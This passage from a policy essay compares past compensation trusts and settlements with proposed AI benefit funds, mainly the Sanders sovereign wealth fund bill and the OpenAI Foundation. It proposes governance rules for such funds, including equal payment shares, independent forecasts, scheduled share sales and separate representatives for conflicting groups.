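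Companies could pay the tax only in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the US Treasury, so existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The same would apply to each type of share, including those with extra votes. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI would fall from 26 percent to 13 percent. The Foundation would also lose its sole power to appoint the company's directors, because the Treasury would receive as many of the special shares that carry this power as the Foundation has.

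The one-time tax would in effect recur, because a company would owe the fund another share for every share it issued later, including those it gave to employees. This would make it expensive to raise money by selling shares. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half owned by the fund, sells $10 billion of new shares at a fair price. It must give the fund the same number for free. The company is now worth $110 billion. New investors own $10 billion of it, the fund's stake has grown from $50 billion to $55 billion, and the original private owners' stake has fallen from $50 billion to $45 billion. Raising $10 billion has cost those owners $5 billion, so companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead.

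Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would choose them with the Senate's consent, four from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and three from lists submitted by the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or join one for five years after leaving the fund. The asbestos trusts, by contrast, let lawyers with thousands of claims sit on the committees that approve the rules.

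The commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from removal, so a court might not uphold that limit. The terms are not staggered, so nearly all the seats could become vacant at about the same time. A party that then held the presidency and both houses of Congress would control every list.

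The payout is less certain than the commission because Congress would have to vote for it. The bill authorizes Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, on checks to the public, health care, education, housing or a clean environment, in whatever proportions it liked. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so 5 percent would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for everyone in America. Alaska's experience suggests that legislators will not reliably choose to send checks.

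The source of the cash is also unclear. The bill provides that no payout "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares, and fast-growing companies usually pay low dividends or none. If the companies paid out 0.5 percent of their value, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 a person. The rest would have to come from shares the commission chose to sell or from money Congress found elsewhere.

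The bill averages the fund's monthly value over one year. If AI shares lost half their value and did not recover, the authorized payout would halve within about a year. Alaska's old formula spread such changes over five years.

Citizens would have few ways to challenge the commission. The bill has no clause letting them sue, and federal courts rarely hear cases from people whose only complaint is how the government manages public money. The commission would have to publish its shareholder votes every quarter, so the public could at least see whether it used its power.

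The bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

### The Windfall Clause and the Windfall Trust

The Windfall Clause leaves open who would run the fund and how it would pay people, and no company appears to have signed it. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example for 2060, a company donates $488 billion, which would come to about $49 each if the fund shared it equally among the ten billion people who may be alive by then.

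The Windfall Trust, which the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies) helped to start, aims to create an international institution that could pay people around the world a share of AI's gains. Its main practical problem is compiling a list of recipients. A national dividend can start from government records, but the World Bank estimates that about 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Many of them are among the world's poorest people and would benefit most from even a small payment.

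OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. From 2019 it capped investors' profits, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and any profit above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring replaced the caps with ordinary shares. This leaves the nonprofit better off if OpenAI is only moderately successful, because it has an immediate stake instead of a claim that might never pay. But if OpenAI earns profits on the scale the Windfall Clause was designed for, the nonprofit may get much less, because investors' gains are no longer capped. California's attorney general accepted that the exchange was fair to the nonprofit, relying on information that OpenAI and its advisers supplied.

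The table compares the terms of the main funds.

| Fund | Source of money | Who chooses the managers | Who may be paid | Who sets the payout | Who can sue or remove the managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI shares | Its own board | Organizations the board selects | Its own board | State attorneys general can sue |
| Public Wealth Fund | Undecided | Undecided | Every citizen | Undecided | Undecided |
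| Sanders bill | Half of AI companies' shares | President, from congressional leaders' lists | Americans, through checks or services | Congress, each year | President can remove for cause |
| Windfall Clause | Share of extreme profits | Undecided | People worldwide | Undecided | Undecided |
| Alaska Permanent Fund | Oil and mineral royalties | Governor | Nearly every resident | Legislature, each year | Governor can remove; residents sued over the payout and lost |

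### Objections to public ownership

Most published criticism concerns the Sanders bill, and much of it is about investment. *An End to AI Competition*, from the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, argues that the bill would slow innovation. Critics told The Center Square, a news site, that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad.

The bill partly addresses the threat of companies moving abroad. A company that moved its headquarters overseas would generally still count as American for tax purposes if its former shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. Such a rule could have helped James Hardie's victims in 2001. But it would do little about investors who put their money into foreign competitors from the start.

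Sanders does not consider slower development a drawback. He said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", so he disagrees with his critics about the aim as well as the likely effects. But the payment of more than $1,000 depends on valuations that assume rapid growth, so a commission that slowed AI down would probably also reduce the payments.

Sanders's office also answered the worry that AI shares might fall, arguing that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. The government would indeed have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would own half of each company and so bear half of any fall in its value. If AI shares halved in value, the authorized payout would drop from over $1,000 a person to about $515, possibly in a recession, when people needed it most. The bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, which would at least keep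 the commission from spending the remaining money to support the share price.

Political control is another objection. With half the votes, the commission could elect about half of each company's directors, and a president's allies might use those seats to reward friendly companies or influence what chatbots tell voters. Sanders replies that a handful of billionaires make these decisions now. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* puts the combined wealth of the eight richest Americans at more than $2.9 trillion and describes them all as AI oligarchs. The limit of four commissioners from one party, the published votes and a ban on coordinating competing companies would help only if the minority commissioners were independent, but the president would choose those commissioners from lists written by the majority party's leaders.

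A government that owned half of the AI industry would also lose money when it regulated the industry strictly. If a new safety rule cut the companies' value by $100 billion, the fund would lose $50 billion and the yearly payout would fall by about $7 a person. Few voters would oppose a safety rule over $7, but a pause in AI development that halved share prices would cost each of them more than $500 a year. States that depended on tobacco payments had a much smaller stake, and some still asked an Illinois court to be more lenient with Philip Morris.

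The bill makes ownership a tool of regulation. The commission must manage the fund to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, and its directors may put those goals ahead of profit without fear of lawsuits from other shareholders. This considerably reduces the commission's own conflict of interest, but it also means that no commissioner has a duty to keep payments high, so citizens who rely on them would have to turn to Congress. Congress would have the conflict instead, because it would both write AI safety laws and decide each year how much of the fund to pay to voters.

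## What the cases share, where they differ, and the rules an AI benefit fund would need

The table compares the main funds by where their money came from, who made the decisions, what proof they required and how they set payouts. The last four columns show how each fund did on the four kinds of failure.

| Fund | Source of money | Who decides | Proof required | How payouts are set | Capture | False claims | Depletion | Poor representation |
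|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manville Trust | Company's cash, insurance, bonds and shares | Trustees, with consent of claimants' lawyers and a future claimants' representative | Medical records and work history | In full until 1990, then a payment percentage | Law firm's suit led to the end of X-ray audits | Common in the 1990s | In 1990 and 2001 | Severe until 1994 |
| Dalkon Shield trust | Mostly the company's buyer | Trustees, under a judge | Signed statement or medical records | Fixed sums or individual offers | None known | Little evidence | None; surplus | Early claimants settled before anyone knew of the surplus |
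| Later asbestos trusts | Companies' cash, insurance and shares | As at Manville | Medical records and work history | Payment percentage | Strong conflicts, harm unproven | Many bad diagnoses, true rate unknown | Some cuts | Company usually nominates the future claimants' representative |
| AHP trust (fen-phen) | Wyeth | Trustees, under a judge | Doctor's reading of an ultrasound | Tables by severity and age | None shown | Severe in 2002 | Threatened, then averted | Some valid claims waited years |
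| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Anthropic | Court and administrator | Ownership of a listed book | Equal share per book | None shown | Low risk | None | Owners of unregistered books left out |
| James Hardie funds | Fixed sum in 2001, share of cash flow since 2007 | Directors, most of them now company appointees | Valid legal claim | In full | Company designed the first fund to suit itself | No major finding | First fund was running out; second needed state loans | No independent voice for victims in 2001 |
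| Fire Victim Trust | Half cash, half PG&E shares | Trustee and a committee of mostly victims' lawyers | Questionnaire and evidence of loss | Payment percentage | One lawyer's loan created a conflict | No major finding | None | Victims voted before the terms were final |
| Black lung fund | Coal tax and Treasury loans | Congress and the Labor Department | Medical evidence that employers can contest | Fixed by law | Companies fought the tax and collateral | No major finding | Insolvent without the Treasury | Miners protected, taxpayers not |
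| Tobacco settlement | Yearly company payments | State legislatures | None; individuals get nothing | State budgets | Much of the money went to other uses | Not applicable | Many states sold future payments | Smokers had no say |
| Opioid settlements | Company payments over many years | Mostly state and local officials | Prescription records for Purdue's victims | Budgets, or set sums for individuals | Some governments replaced their own spending | Little evidence | Mallinckrodt left about $1 billion unpaid | People with addictions seldom decide |

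Bad forecasts are the most common problem. Claims on the Manville, AHP and first James Hardie funds ran far above the estimates, and the black lung fund received less tax than the government expected. The estimate for the Dalkon Shield trust was too high, which left a surplus. Bad forecasts did the most damage where a fund promised full payment and nobody had to add money if it ran short, as at Manville in 1988 and James Hardie in 2001. The black lung fund made a similar promise, but the Treasury lent it the difference.

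False claims were worst where a large payment depended on a doctor's judgment and law firms paid for favorable readings. They were a much smaller problem where a fund worked from a list, as in *Bartz*, or where employers had a motive to contest weak claims, as with black lung.

People who had no representative at the negotiations usually got the worst terms. Smokers and future asbestos claimants are the clearest examples. Authors left out of *Bartz* fit the pattern less well, because they also had weaker legal claims.

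Some other lessons rest mainly on one case each. Mallinckrodt is the only funder here that avoided paying most of what it had promised. Manville offers the best evidence on separate representatives, because much the same parties negotiated a rescue both with and without them. The evidence on holding a funder's shares comes mostly from the Fire Victim Trust, where the risk paid off. The rules below on those points therefore depend more on reasoning than on a long record of failures.

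### Pay everyone the same share

A fund should pay each eligible person a share of the money it has, and never pay claims in full in the order they are filed. The Manville trust projected that if it kept paying in full, more than 400,000 claims would go unpaid. A fund for claimants can apply a payment percentage to each claim, and a fund for all citizens can pay out a set percentage of its value each year.

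This hurts people who need money early. Some fire victims waited until 2026 for the last of their awards. Many asbestos trusts reduce the problem by letting claimants in extreme hardship move up the queue, according to RAND.

A fund that has to cut payments should backdate the cut so that nobody can file early to beat it. The Manville trust did this in June 2001, when it halved its payment percentage for claims filed since about October 2000. But when it tightened its rules in 2002, it kept accepting claims under the old rules until October 2003, and filings jumped that year. The trust's chief financial officer testified that the jump was probably due to a rush before the deadline (Lederer, 2005, *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act*).

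Many beneficiaries would prefer a fixed sum because their rents are fixed. Disabled miners receive one, but only because the Treasury covers their fund's shortfalls. A fund without that backing can steady its payments by averaging its value over several years, as Alaska's old formula did.

### Publish a yearly forecast that the funder did not commission

James Hardie's actuaries sharply raised their estimate once they worked for the victims' foundation, and the company had controlled the data behind their earlier, lower figure. An AI benefit fund's trustees or an outside authority should hire the forecasters, give them the claims records and publish the forecast.

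A forecast can be wrong even when it is independent of the funder. The Manville trust hired its own experts, who in 1993 forecast 48,600 claims for 2002 to 2049. In 2001 they forecast 1,422,000 for the same period, according to *Testimony of Mr. David T. Austern* (2002). One reason for the increase was that the experts had assumed people would fall ill and see a doctor before finding a lawyer, but mass screening often reversed that order.

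The later forecasts were more accurate than the first. Lederer calculated that by 2005, claims for noncancerous conditions were 163 percent above the 1993 forecast, 12 percent above the 1997 forecast and 22 percent below the 2001 forecast. Because the first two forecasts were too low and the last was too high, a fund cannot simply add a margin to every estimate. It has to keep revising its forecast and adjust payments each time.

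The forecast should also include unlikely outcomes. In 1983 the epidemiologist Alexander Walker made a central estimate of 45,000 claims against Manville through 2009, but warned that the total could pass 600,000 if many people with minimal changes on their X-rays filed. About 573,000 noncancer claims arrived, so the planners would have done better to take his warning more seriously than his central estimate.

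Publishing a gloomy forecast could set off a rush to claim. That happened at Manville, where claimants sued partly because they feared the money would run out. But rushing could help them only because the trust paid the first claimants in full. With equal shares and backdated cuts, early filers gain much less.

### Sell the funder's shares on a fixed schedule

The Fire Victim Trust exposed its beneficiaries to a large risk by waiting nineteen months to sell its first PG&E shares. Under a schedule, the trustee would sell a set fraction of the shares each quarter, whatever the price, and put any money the fund doesn't pay out into a broad mix of assets. Norway's oil fund, for example, invests in thousands of companies, according to the British magazine Prospect. Trustees who follow a schedule also have no target price to keep secret and no reason to hope that regulators treat the company leniently.

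A schedule for selling shares would probably have cost the fire victims money. If the trust had sold half its shares at $10, roughly the price in the summer of 2021, and the rest at its actual average of $15.20, it would have raised about $1.2 billion less. A family with a $300,000 award would have received about $19,000 less. But the trustee could not have known in advance that the price would rise.

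There is also a principled case for keeping the shares. Section 524(g) requires an asbestos trust to own, or have the right to own, a majority of a company's voting shares. RAND quotes a legal scholar who saw this as a way to align future claimants' interest in payment with the company's interest in survival. That reasoning makes sense when the company's only remaining duty to claimants is to pay them, but less so for a public that also has to decide whether the company's products are safe.

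For an AI benefit fund, selling also means giving up some of the gains it exists to share, although a broad portfolio would keep part of them.

### Secure the payments promised for later

Mallinckrodt's opioid trust recovered about a fifth of the $1.275 billion it was still owed because it had no claim on the company's assets. A fund that accepts promises of future payment should have collateral or a clause that restores the original debt on default. It should also be able to sue the parent company and any successor, because James Hardie moved its profits out of its victims' reach. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that companies would evade the Windfall Clause through loopholes or accounting, and thought careful drafting could solve only part of the problem.

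Collateral ties up money that a company could invest, and half of the self-insured coal companies appealed when the Labor Department asked for it. An AI company might refuse to sign a pledge that requires collateral. It is more likely to agree while huge profits still look remote. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. Discounted at 10 percent a year, the pledge would cost it only about $649 million in expected value, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

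A company with a 1 percent chance of owing that much will not set aside billions now. It could instead agree that a missed payment automatically gives the fund shares that rank above ordinary ones. Those shares would be worth a lot in the case that matters, when the company is making enormous profits and refuses to pay.

### Give conflicting groups separate representatives

A court rejected the first rescue of the Manville trust because the same people had consented on behalf of groups with opposed interests. Representatives for each group then negotiated a deal that lasted, although most claimants waited more than four years for payments to resume. An AI benefit fund would have at least two groups with opposed interests, because adults alive now would gain from high payouts while children and people not yet born would gain from low ones. If the fund also helped displaced workers, their interests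 would conflict with everyone else's.

Each group needs a representative who owes a duty only to that group and can veto changes that harm it. Neither the funder nor anyone who would gain from a decision against the group should choose that representative. The fees are modest. RAND found that future claimants' representatives commonly earned $600 an hour, so a full-time representative would cost about $1.2 million a year, which is 1.2 percent of a $100 million trust and a negligible share of a national fund.

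It is hard to decide how many groups should have a veto. Any large population can be divided into many groups, and a fund that gave each one a veto could never change anything. The veto should therefore cover only a few decisions, above all the payout rate. A fixed rule can also provide some of the protection. Alaska's constitution has protected its fund's capital for fifty years without a representative for future residents.

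### Keep people who profit from payouts from approving the rules

Law firms usually take about a quarter of each asbestos payment, and they also sit on the committees that must approve changes to the payment percentage and the design of audits. At Manville, claims fell while the trust was auditing X-rays and rose steeply after a law firm's suit ended the audit. Lederer thought the audit might partly explain the fall. No court has found that committee members betrayed future claimants, but a rule against this conflict of interest would burden a fund so little that it is justified without such a finding.

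Claimants' lawyers should be able to advise, object and go to court, but not to veto checks on their own clients' claims. Excluding them from the vote loses some expertise. It could also give the funder or the trustees too much power, since these lawyers are often the only people who know the claimants and have a reason to fight for them. This risk is the strongest argument for the present system, so the rule should be paired with independent representatives.

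CPP Investments, Canada's national pension investor, is a working model for larger funds. It manages more than C$700 billion. According to the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, an independent process selects its directors for their expertise, and the directors appoint the managers. But if a fund pays all citizens, any citizen who serves as a director profits from the payments, however the directors are chosen. Politicians who seek citizens' votes also have a conflict of interest, so the law itself should limit the yearly payout.

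### Publish costs and payments

GAO could not obtain all the annual reports that asbestos trusts had to file for 2010, and some of the opioid money does not appear in public records. A fund should publish audited accounts in a standard format and anonymized data on every payment.

Good data helps people outside the fund as well. GlobalTort, a blog by the lawyer Kirk Hartley, cites a 2005 ruling in the bankruptcy of the car-parts maker Federal-Mogul, where experts for rival groups of creditors all based their forecasts partly on Manville's claims records.

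Published figures also let readers check criticism of a trust. *Manville Asbestos Trust Continues to Receive and Pay Material Amounts* (Hartley, 2011) criticized the trust for paying so many people who did not have cancer. It quoted the trust's report for the first quarter of 2011, when the trust settled about 11,600 claims for an average of $3,300 each. According to the same report, cancer patients received 76 percent of the payments, which considerably weakens the criticism.

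The public needs to know the amounts, the type of claim and the law firm involved, but not claimants' names. Publishing only that information would answer the trusts' objection that disclosure exposes medical histories. GAO found that at least one trust's financial report went much further and listed claimants and what each received.

### Bind any government that receives the money

States spent much of their tobacco settlement money on things unrelated to tobacco because no rule stopped them. The opioid agreements did better by requiring governments to spend at least 85 percent on remediation, but most states still let governments use the money to replace their own spending. A stronger rule would also require a government to maintain its earlier spending and would name an authority to audit it.

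Direct payments to citizens need protection too. Alaska's fund holds $91 billion and is paying residents $1,200 each in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Five percent of the fund would be about $4.6 billion, or roughly $6,100 for each of some 740,000 residents. The cash payment is only about a fifth of that, though the fund also pays for public services in a state with no income tax. If Congress divided the Sanders fund's payout the same way, a check of about $1,000 would fall to about $200.

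A rule that binds a government makes it harder to respond to a recession or a war, and elected legislators can fairly claim the right to set priorities. In the United States, one Congress also can't bind the next with an ordinary law. The Social Security Act of 1935 provided for a large reserve, but Congress had largely abandoned the plan within four years, according to the Hoover Institution. Canada makes such a reversal harder by requiring broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces to change the law on its pension fund.

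When Congress creates a fund, it can at least decide what happens if it later does nothing. Black lung benefits continue without a yearly vote because the law already appropriates the money, but the higher coal tax lapsed twice because Congress did not vote to extend it. A fund is much safer if its payments continue unless Congress stops them than if they need approval every year.

### What each payment could afford to check

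The Sanders fund could pay each American about $1,045 a year, according to The Center Square. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion would cover a single payment of about $20 to everyone in the world.

In 1995 the Manville trust projected that it would spend $164 per claim on operations for the rest of the decade, a figure still useful for comparison. Prices have roughly doubled since then, so the same work might now cost more than $300.

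| | Manville Trust, 2024 | Sanders fund | OpenAI Foundation, if it paid everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per person or claim | about $3,600 | about $1,045 a year | about $20, once |
| $164 as a share of one payment | 4.5% | 16% | about 800% |
| Cost of checking everyone at $164 | $2.2 million | $55 billion | $1.3 trillion |

Checking claims is worthwhile if it prevents more in false payments than it costs. At $164 per check, more than 4.5 percent of Manville's claims would have to be false, or 16 percent of claims for a single payment of $1,045. A $164 check on a $20 payment would cost more than it saved even if every claim were false. The Manville calculation uses payment figures published by Motley Rice.

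The national fund has an advantage because it pays the same people every year. A false name left on the list for ten years would cost it $10,450, so a single $164 check at enrollment would pay for itself if as few as 1.6 percent of names were false. Matching every applicant against tax and Social Security records costs far less than $164. The fund could afford to do that and have staff investigate the cases that don't match, but not to review everyone's file every year.

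If a fund paid everyone in the world $20, it could afford to check recipients only by automatically matching them against lists that governments or mobile-payment companies already keep. Thomson Reuters's settlement fund spent about 77 cents on administration for each claim that passed its first filter. At that rate, processing claims from eight billion people would cost about $6 billion, or less than 4 percent of the $160 billion in payments. But automated matching relies on phones and payment accounts, which many of the poorest people lack.

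The Foundation could pay more to fewer people. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the number of people in extreme poverty at nearly 700 million. Dividing $167 billion among them would give each about $240. Someone would have to check who was poor, and at $164 each, the checks would use up more than two-thirds of the money. Paying everyone in the poorest villages, without testing each household, would be much cheaper to administer. Grants to organizations would avoid individual checks, but someone would have to supervise the organizations.

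A fund for workers who lost their jobs to AI could afford to spend far more on checking each claim. If it paid each worker $20,000, a $164 check would break even when fewer than 1 percent of claims were false, and a check costing several times as much would break even at a modest rate of fraud. The fund would also need such checks to decide why each person had lost a job.

### Where the comparison fails

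Most AI benefit funds would have no injury to verify. They would not need X-ray readers or screening vans, and lawyers would have much less influence because a citizen who is already on a list doesn't need one. The rules on equal shares and published accounts would apply unchanged. The ban on interested decision-makers would also apply, but mainly to politicians, fund managers and AI companies. Identity fraud would remain a problem, and a fund for displaced workers would face all the old problems of proof.

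Asbestos trustees knew roughly what they owned but had to guess how many people would claim. A citizens' fund has the opposite problem, because governments can predict the number of citizens years ahead with small errors, but AI shares could halve or triple in value. Forecasters would therefore need to estimate asset values and income, and the rules on selling shares and securing promises would matter more than they did for most asbestos trusts. A payout set as a percentage of the fund's value would adjust automatically as that value changed.

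The most serious difference is bargaining power. Asbestos claimants could offer a company an end to lawsuits, which it badly wanted, and just over a quarter of them could block its plan. The citizens an AI benefit fund would serve have given up no right to sue, so they have nothing to trade. The rules on representation and collateral would be desirable for them but much harder to obtain.

Governments can supply some of the missing leverage. James Hardie agreed to pay more than the law required because it faced union bans and possible legislation. OpenAI made commitments to California's attorney general so that he would not oppose its restructuring. The best time to write these rules into an AI benefit fund is when a company needs public approval, since it has little reason to accept them afterward.

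People outside the funder's country have even less leverage. Dennis and colleagues warned that powerful states could use shared AI benefits to pressure weaker ones, and recommended that low- and middle-income countries take part in decisions on AI governance. They also noted that governments could make benefits conditional on following safety standards. That might encourage cooperation, but poor families could also lose their payments because of a decision their government made. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) likewise combines sharing the money with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. A fund could instead attach safety conditions to access to AI systems and leave cash payments unconditional.

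The Hoover Institution's main concern about a public AI fund is how it would be governed, and most of the eight rules deal with that. They do not address its further concern that the fund could weaken innovation. Norway's money came from oil, which was in the ground whatever the government did, whereas AI's value depends on companies continuing to invest. Taking half their shares could shrink the gains before any are distributed. This objection is about how the money is raised, and even a well-run fund could be financed by a badly designed tax.

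### Two AI funds measured against the rules

The Sanders bill and the OpenAI Foundation are the two funds with enough detail in their documents to test.

| Rule | Sanders bill | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a share of what exists | Meets: 5% of average value, less costs | Open: no minimum and no promise to individuals |
| Yearly independent forecast | Partly meets: Treasury reports | Misses: publishes asset values but no required forecast |
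| Sell shares on a schedule | Misses: payouts may not require sales | Misses: no duty to diversify |
| Secure later contributions | Meets: takes shares at once | Mostly meets: already holds shares |
| Separate representatives | Misses: no seat for recipients or future citizens | Misses: relies on the attorney general |
| Exclude people who profit | Mostly meets: strict limits on commissioners | Misses: most directors also sat on the company's board |
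| Publish costs and payments | Partly meets: votes and directors' positions | Partly meets: tax filings and grant announcements |
| Bind governments | Misses: Congress decides every year | Not applicable: mostly pays nonprofits |

Whether the U.S. Senate bill provides for an adequate forecast is less clear-cut than its text suggests. The bill would make the fund one of the Treasury's trust funds, and existing tax law requires the Treasury to report to Congress each year on the condition of such funds and their five-year outlook. But the Treasury secretary would also value any shares that have no market price, using a recent sale, an appraisal or another reasonable method. A high valuation would raise the authorized payout, so a secretary who wanted larger checks before an election would have a reason to choose one. An independent valuer would remove that temptation at little cost.

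The bill reserves one seat for a representative of labor and another for someone with experience of running a pension fund or similar institution. Neither member would have a duty to the people who receive the checks. The easiest large improvement would be to appropriate the 5 percent permanently, so that payments went out unless Congress voted to stop them. Adding a schedule for selling shares would be much harder, because the bill is also meant to give the public control of AI companies, and the commission must hold the shares to vote them. The bill's supporters would have to decide which aim matters more.

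The OpenAI Foundation's biggest weakness is that one board decides when to sell shares, how much to give and whether to confront the company. Selling a tenth of its $140 billion in shares each year would raise about $14 billion a year at the end-2025 valuation. Its power to appoint the company's directors comes from special shares, so it could probably sell ordinary ones without losing control. Under existing law, the Foundation could adopt a schedule now for selling shares once OpenAI goes public, and could fill the next vacancies on its own board with people who have no seat on the company's board.
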